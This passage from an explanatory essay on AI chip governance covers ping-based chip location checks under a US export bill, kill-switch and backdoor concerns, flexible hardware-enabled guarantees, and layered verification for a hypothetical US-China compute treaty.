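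A slow reply proves very little, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor answers in 30 milliseconds, it could be up to 4,500 km from the server, a range that includes most of China. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest time to reduce the effect of network delays. The test is also less useful near a border. Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is about 250 km from Taipei, so a server in Taipei could rule out Fuzhou only if the reply arrived in under 1.7 milliseconds.

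Smugglers can evade a location check based on signal travel time in two ways. One is to extract the chip's secret key, after which a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key, and it fails if anyone at the factory kept a copy. The other is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A missing reply doesn't prove smuggling, because some honest owners also keep their chips offline for security, and chips sometimes break.

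A chip's failure to respond therefore gives inspectors a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove a violation. Suppose the department tracks a million chips and 1 percent of them fail to respond in a given month for innocent reasons. It would have 10,000 chips to account for, though many would be in the same buildings. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the law would require ten extra staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the agency that enforces export controls already has extremely constrained resources.

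*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways of locating a chip by whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily inspectors can repeat them. The researchers preferred pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over other methods such as video inspections and inventory software. They expect such a system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and to make smuggling more expensive, but they found significant shortcomings that they think the debate has neglected.

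### Whether a disclosed check is a backdoor

Supporters of the bill have a good case that it doesn't create a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden and Congress has debated this mechanism in public for a year and a half. A ping discloses which chip responded and roughly how far away it is. It doesn't read the owner's data, and it can't stop the chip. Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres for security, according to Reuters. Foreign buyers might gain, because the bill calls for the department to consider relaxing export limits for chips that have the mechanism.

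The opponents' best argument is that customers can't verify what the firmware does. Even if a law limits it to answering pings, a buyer in Brazil can't check, because the code is closed and signed by Nvidia. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the mechanism could introduce vulnerabilities. The code would handle a secret key and listen to the network, and a mistake in it might affect every exported chip. Juniper's customers learned in 2015 that intruders can also use a weakness someone else designed. The register of chips and their users would also be worth stealing.

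Some of this danger exists without the bill. Nvidia already writes and signs the firmware, and its data-centre chips since the H100 contain keys that prove their identity to a remote computer. The ping would add less to what Nvidia could do to its customers than to what the American government could ask of Nvidia, since officials would have a standing right to demand a firmware function that customers could not refuse.

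Adding a kill switch afterwards would take little extra engineering. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes one possible basis, called "offline licensing". A chip does a fixed amount of work and then stops until it receives a new digitally signed licence, so whoever holds the signing key can disable the chip by withholding the next licence. If the department issued licences only after a successful ping, it would be geofencing the chips. Chips would also stop by accident if the licensing service failed for long enough.

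The government could let buyers check more of its promises by requiring Nvidia to publish the code that answers pings and to let owners log every ping. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers instead of the chip designers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would reassure a competitor of Nvidia's more than it would reassure a foreign government, because the American agency that enforces the export controls would certify that third party.

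In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

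Foster sponsors the bill and benefits from this account, but it fits what Nvidia has since done. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, according to Faisal. The software can track processors for American government audits.

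Reber's post had defended optional, user-controlled software rather than controls built into the hardware. Software that a customer must install to keep buying chips falls between the two. Nvidia made this announcement three days before its chief executive acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

This evidence doesn't establish whether pings would work against determined smugglers. Nvidia can very probably make a chip respond to a server, but neither Foster's account nor Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can protect the chip's key from an owner with a laboratory.

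The episode is evidence of both the strength and the limits of state power over chipmakers. The United States can plausibly use export law to get a new function into most of the world's AI chips without interfering in a fab. But it has needed more than eighteen months and an act of Congress to come close, and the result is public and weaker than the sponsors first wanted.

### Why a treaty needs more than an export rule does

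An export control requires only the American government to trust the mechanism in the chip. An agreement between rivals is harder because both sides have to trust the mechanism. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing unless it had passed safety tests. The largest models need tens of thousands of chips, so each government could try to verify what the other's chips were doing. Neither would let foreign inspectors read its code or copy its models, so the evidence would have to come from the chips.

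Each government would then have two opposite worries, depending on whose chips they were.

| Chips | What the owner's government might fear | What the other government might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | An American backdoor that leaks secrets or stops the chips | Chinese engineers have altered the chips to under-report their work |
| Huawei chips in China | Foreign tampering with design software or equipment | Huawei or SMIC built in false reporting |
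| Nvidia chips in the United States | Tampering at a foreign fab or packaging plant | Nvidia built in false reporting for its own government |

So far, a compromised chip has meant one that works against its owner. Under a treaty, a chip could also be compromised for its owner's benefit and give everyone else false information. A state-backed national chipmaker doesn't prevent this, because the more control a state has over its chipmaker, the less its rival can trust that company's chips.

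### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed proposal for such a chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip that would monitor the chip's use and check that it follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would protect them from physical tampering.

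Under the imaginary treaty, the two governments would write the computing limit as a small program and sign it. Each guarantee processor would check the signatures and load the program. During training, it would count the work going through the AI chip. At the end, it would sign a statement that the run had stayed under the limit, without disclosing the model or its data. It could also block a run that was about to exceed the limit. Cutting into the enclosure to change the count should trigger a response, such as erasing the signing key.

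The system is "flexible" because its owners can update the rules after the chips are made. A limit written into the circuit in 2027 might be useless by 2029. But a chip that will enforce any properly signed rule has, in effect, a general-purpose kill switch, so it matters who can sign the rules. If the chip accepted only rules signed by both governments, neither could shut down the other's data centres alone, but neither could tighten an outdated rule alone either. Aarne and Petrie discuss safeguards against abuse of the kill switch in a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

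Their other companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, covers several ways to build the system. The cheapest is to change the firmware of existing chips, which requires trusting the vendor's signing key. The report concentrates on a design called an "interlock", which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the paths that carry data to and from the AI chip. This would make it harder for a chip that misreports its work to hide calculations from the processor, since every large calculation needs data that travels along those paths.

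Petrie and colleagues want the whole system to be open source, so that American and Chinese engineers could look for backdoors in the same published design. Open source would deal with much of the danger from a dishonest designer, which inspecting the chips alone can't do. Open root-of-trust designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are a possible starting point.

### Why the manufacturer remains the obstacle

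Once the engineers had agreed on a design, someone would still have to manufacture it. TSMC is the obvious choice for a fast AI chip, but China might reasonably suspect that American officials could influence a company that depends on American machines and customers. The United States would have similar doubts about chips made by SMIC. A cell swap like the one Dorschel and colleagues tried on an open processor might make a guarantee processor accept a false signature, and the change would not appear in the published design.

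Two large studies of how states could verify an AI agreement appeared in 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues. Both treat backdoors inserted by foundries and vendors as an unsolved problem.

Rival states face a harder version of the hospital's problem because the stakes are higher. A state that could secretly train a powerful model while its rival kept to the limit might gain a decisive military advantage, so it could justify spending billions on one backdoor. The treaty would put the same guarantee processor in every AI chip, so that backdoor could cause a common-mode compromise, affecting all of them. Researchers have not shown that they can find small changes in chips made with leading-edge processes, as AI chips are.

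One way round this is to make the guarantee processor a separate chip, using a mature manufacturing process. Each state could then make copies in its own fab and inspect the other's under a microscope. But a chip made this way would be too slow to monitor everything a new AI chip does. An H100 moves about 3,350 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, while its network link in a typical server carries about 50, nearly 70 times less. A slow, inspectable device therefore has a much better chance of monitoring the network link than of monitoring the H100 itself.

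### Checks that do not rely on the AI chip

Baker and colleagues build on that difference. Only one of their six layers of verification relies on security features inside AI chips. Two more use separate devices, which are taps on a data centre's network cables and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

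A tap doesn't need to interpret the data passing between chips. It could store hashes of the data, which would let inspectors detect later changes without revealing the data itself. Inspectors would later choose pieces of the work at random, and the owner would have to supply the code and data for them. A neutral data centre that both governments trusted would run those pieces again. If the results didn't match the stored hashes, or the work wasn't what the owner had declared, the inspectors would know that something was wrong.

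Inspectors can check a training run by repeating a small random sample of it. If the run has 10,000 equal pieces and the owner has lied about 100 of them, repeating 300 random pieces gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one lie and uses 3 percent of the original computing. However, AI chips add long lists of numbers in varying order and round off as they go, so even an honest repeat may differ slightly. A plain hash would then fail to match, and inspectors would have to record enough detail to compare results within a tolerance.

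The neutral centre needs chips too, but it can guard against backdoors in ways that a commercial data centre can't. It can stay off the internet, which makes it harder to get stolen secrets out, and it can run the same piece of work on an Nvidia chip and a Huawei chip and compare the answers. It also doesn't need to be fast. Deciding who runs the centre is harder. Crypto AG's customers also thought they were safe with a company in neutral Switzerland, so both governments would want their own guards and engineers in the building.

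Somebody also has to make the network taps, and each side must be able to trust that the other has not altered them. British and Norwegian scientists faced much the same problem in arms control from 2007, when they began jointly designing a device to confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design. The device measured radiation and showed only a red or a green light. A common remedy is to build many identical copies and let the suspicious side choose some at random to take apart.

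If the host country supplies 100 taps, ten of them secretly altered, and inspectors dismantle 30, they have about a 98 percent chance of picking at least one altered tap. If the host alters only one, that tap has a 70 percent chance of escaping inspection, but a single blind tap would hide little of a run that uses thousands of chips. The inspectors must also recognise the alteration. That is realistic for taps made with a 65 nm process, in which Puschner and colleagues found every change, but much less so for AI chips.

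Six layers protect less well if one act of tampering can defeat several of them. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation and all six are independent, a cheat escapes 1.6 percent of the time. If one compromised supplier disables all three hardware layers, the figure rises to 12.5 percent. States would therefore do better to buy the taps and sensors from different fabs, which is feasible because many companies can make such simple chips.

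Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these technologies. Taps also cannot detect undeclared data centres, so states would still need spies and satellites to look for them.

The layered checks are less useful to a state that worries about losing its own supply of computing. They might show China that American companies were keeping to a limit, but not that Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres would keep working during a war. Guards on the network could block a shutdown command from outside, but a trigger hidden in the pictures or text used to train a model would be much harder to block. The surest protection is for a state to use AI chips that its own companies have designed and made. Most countries can't do this, but China is already accepting slower chips partly for this reason.
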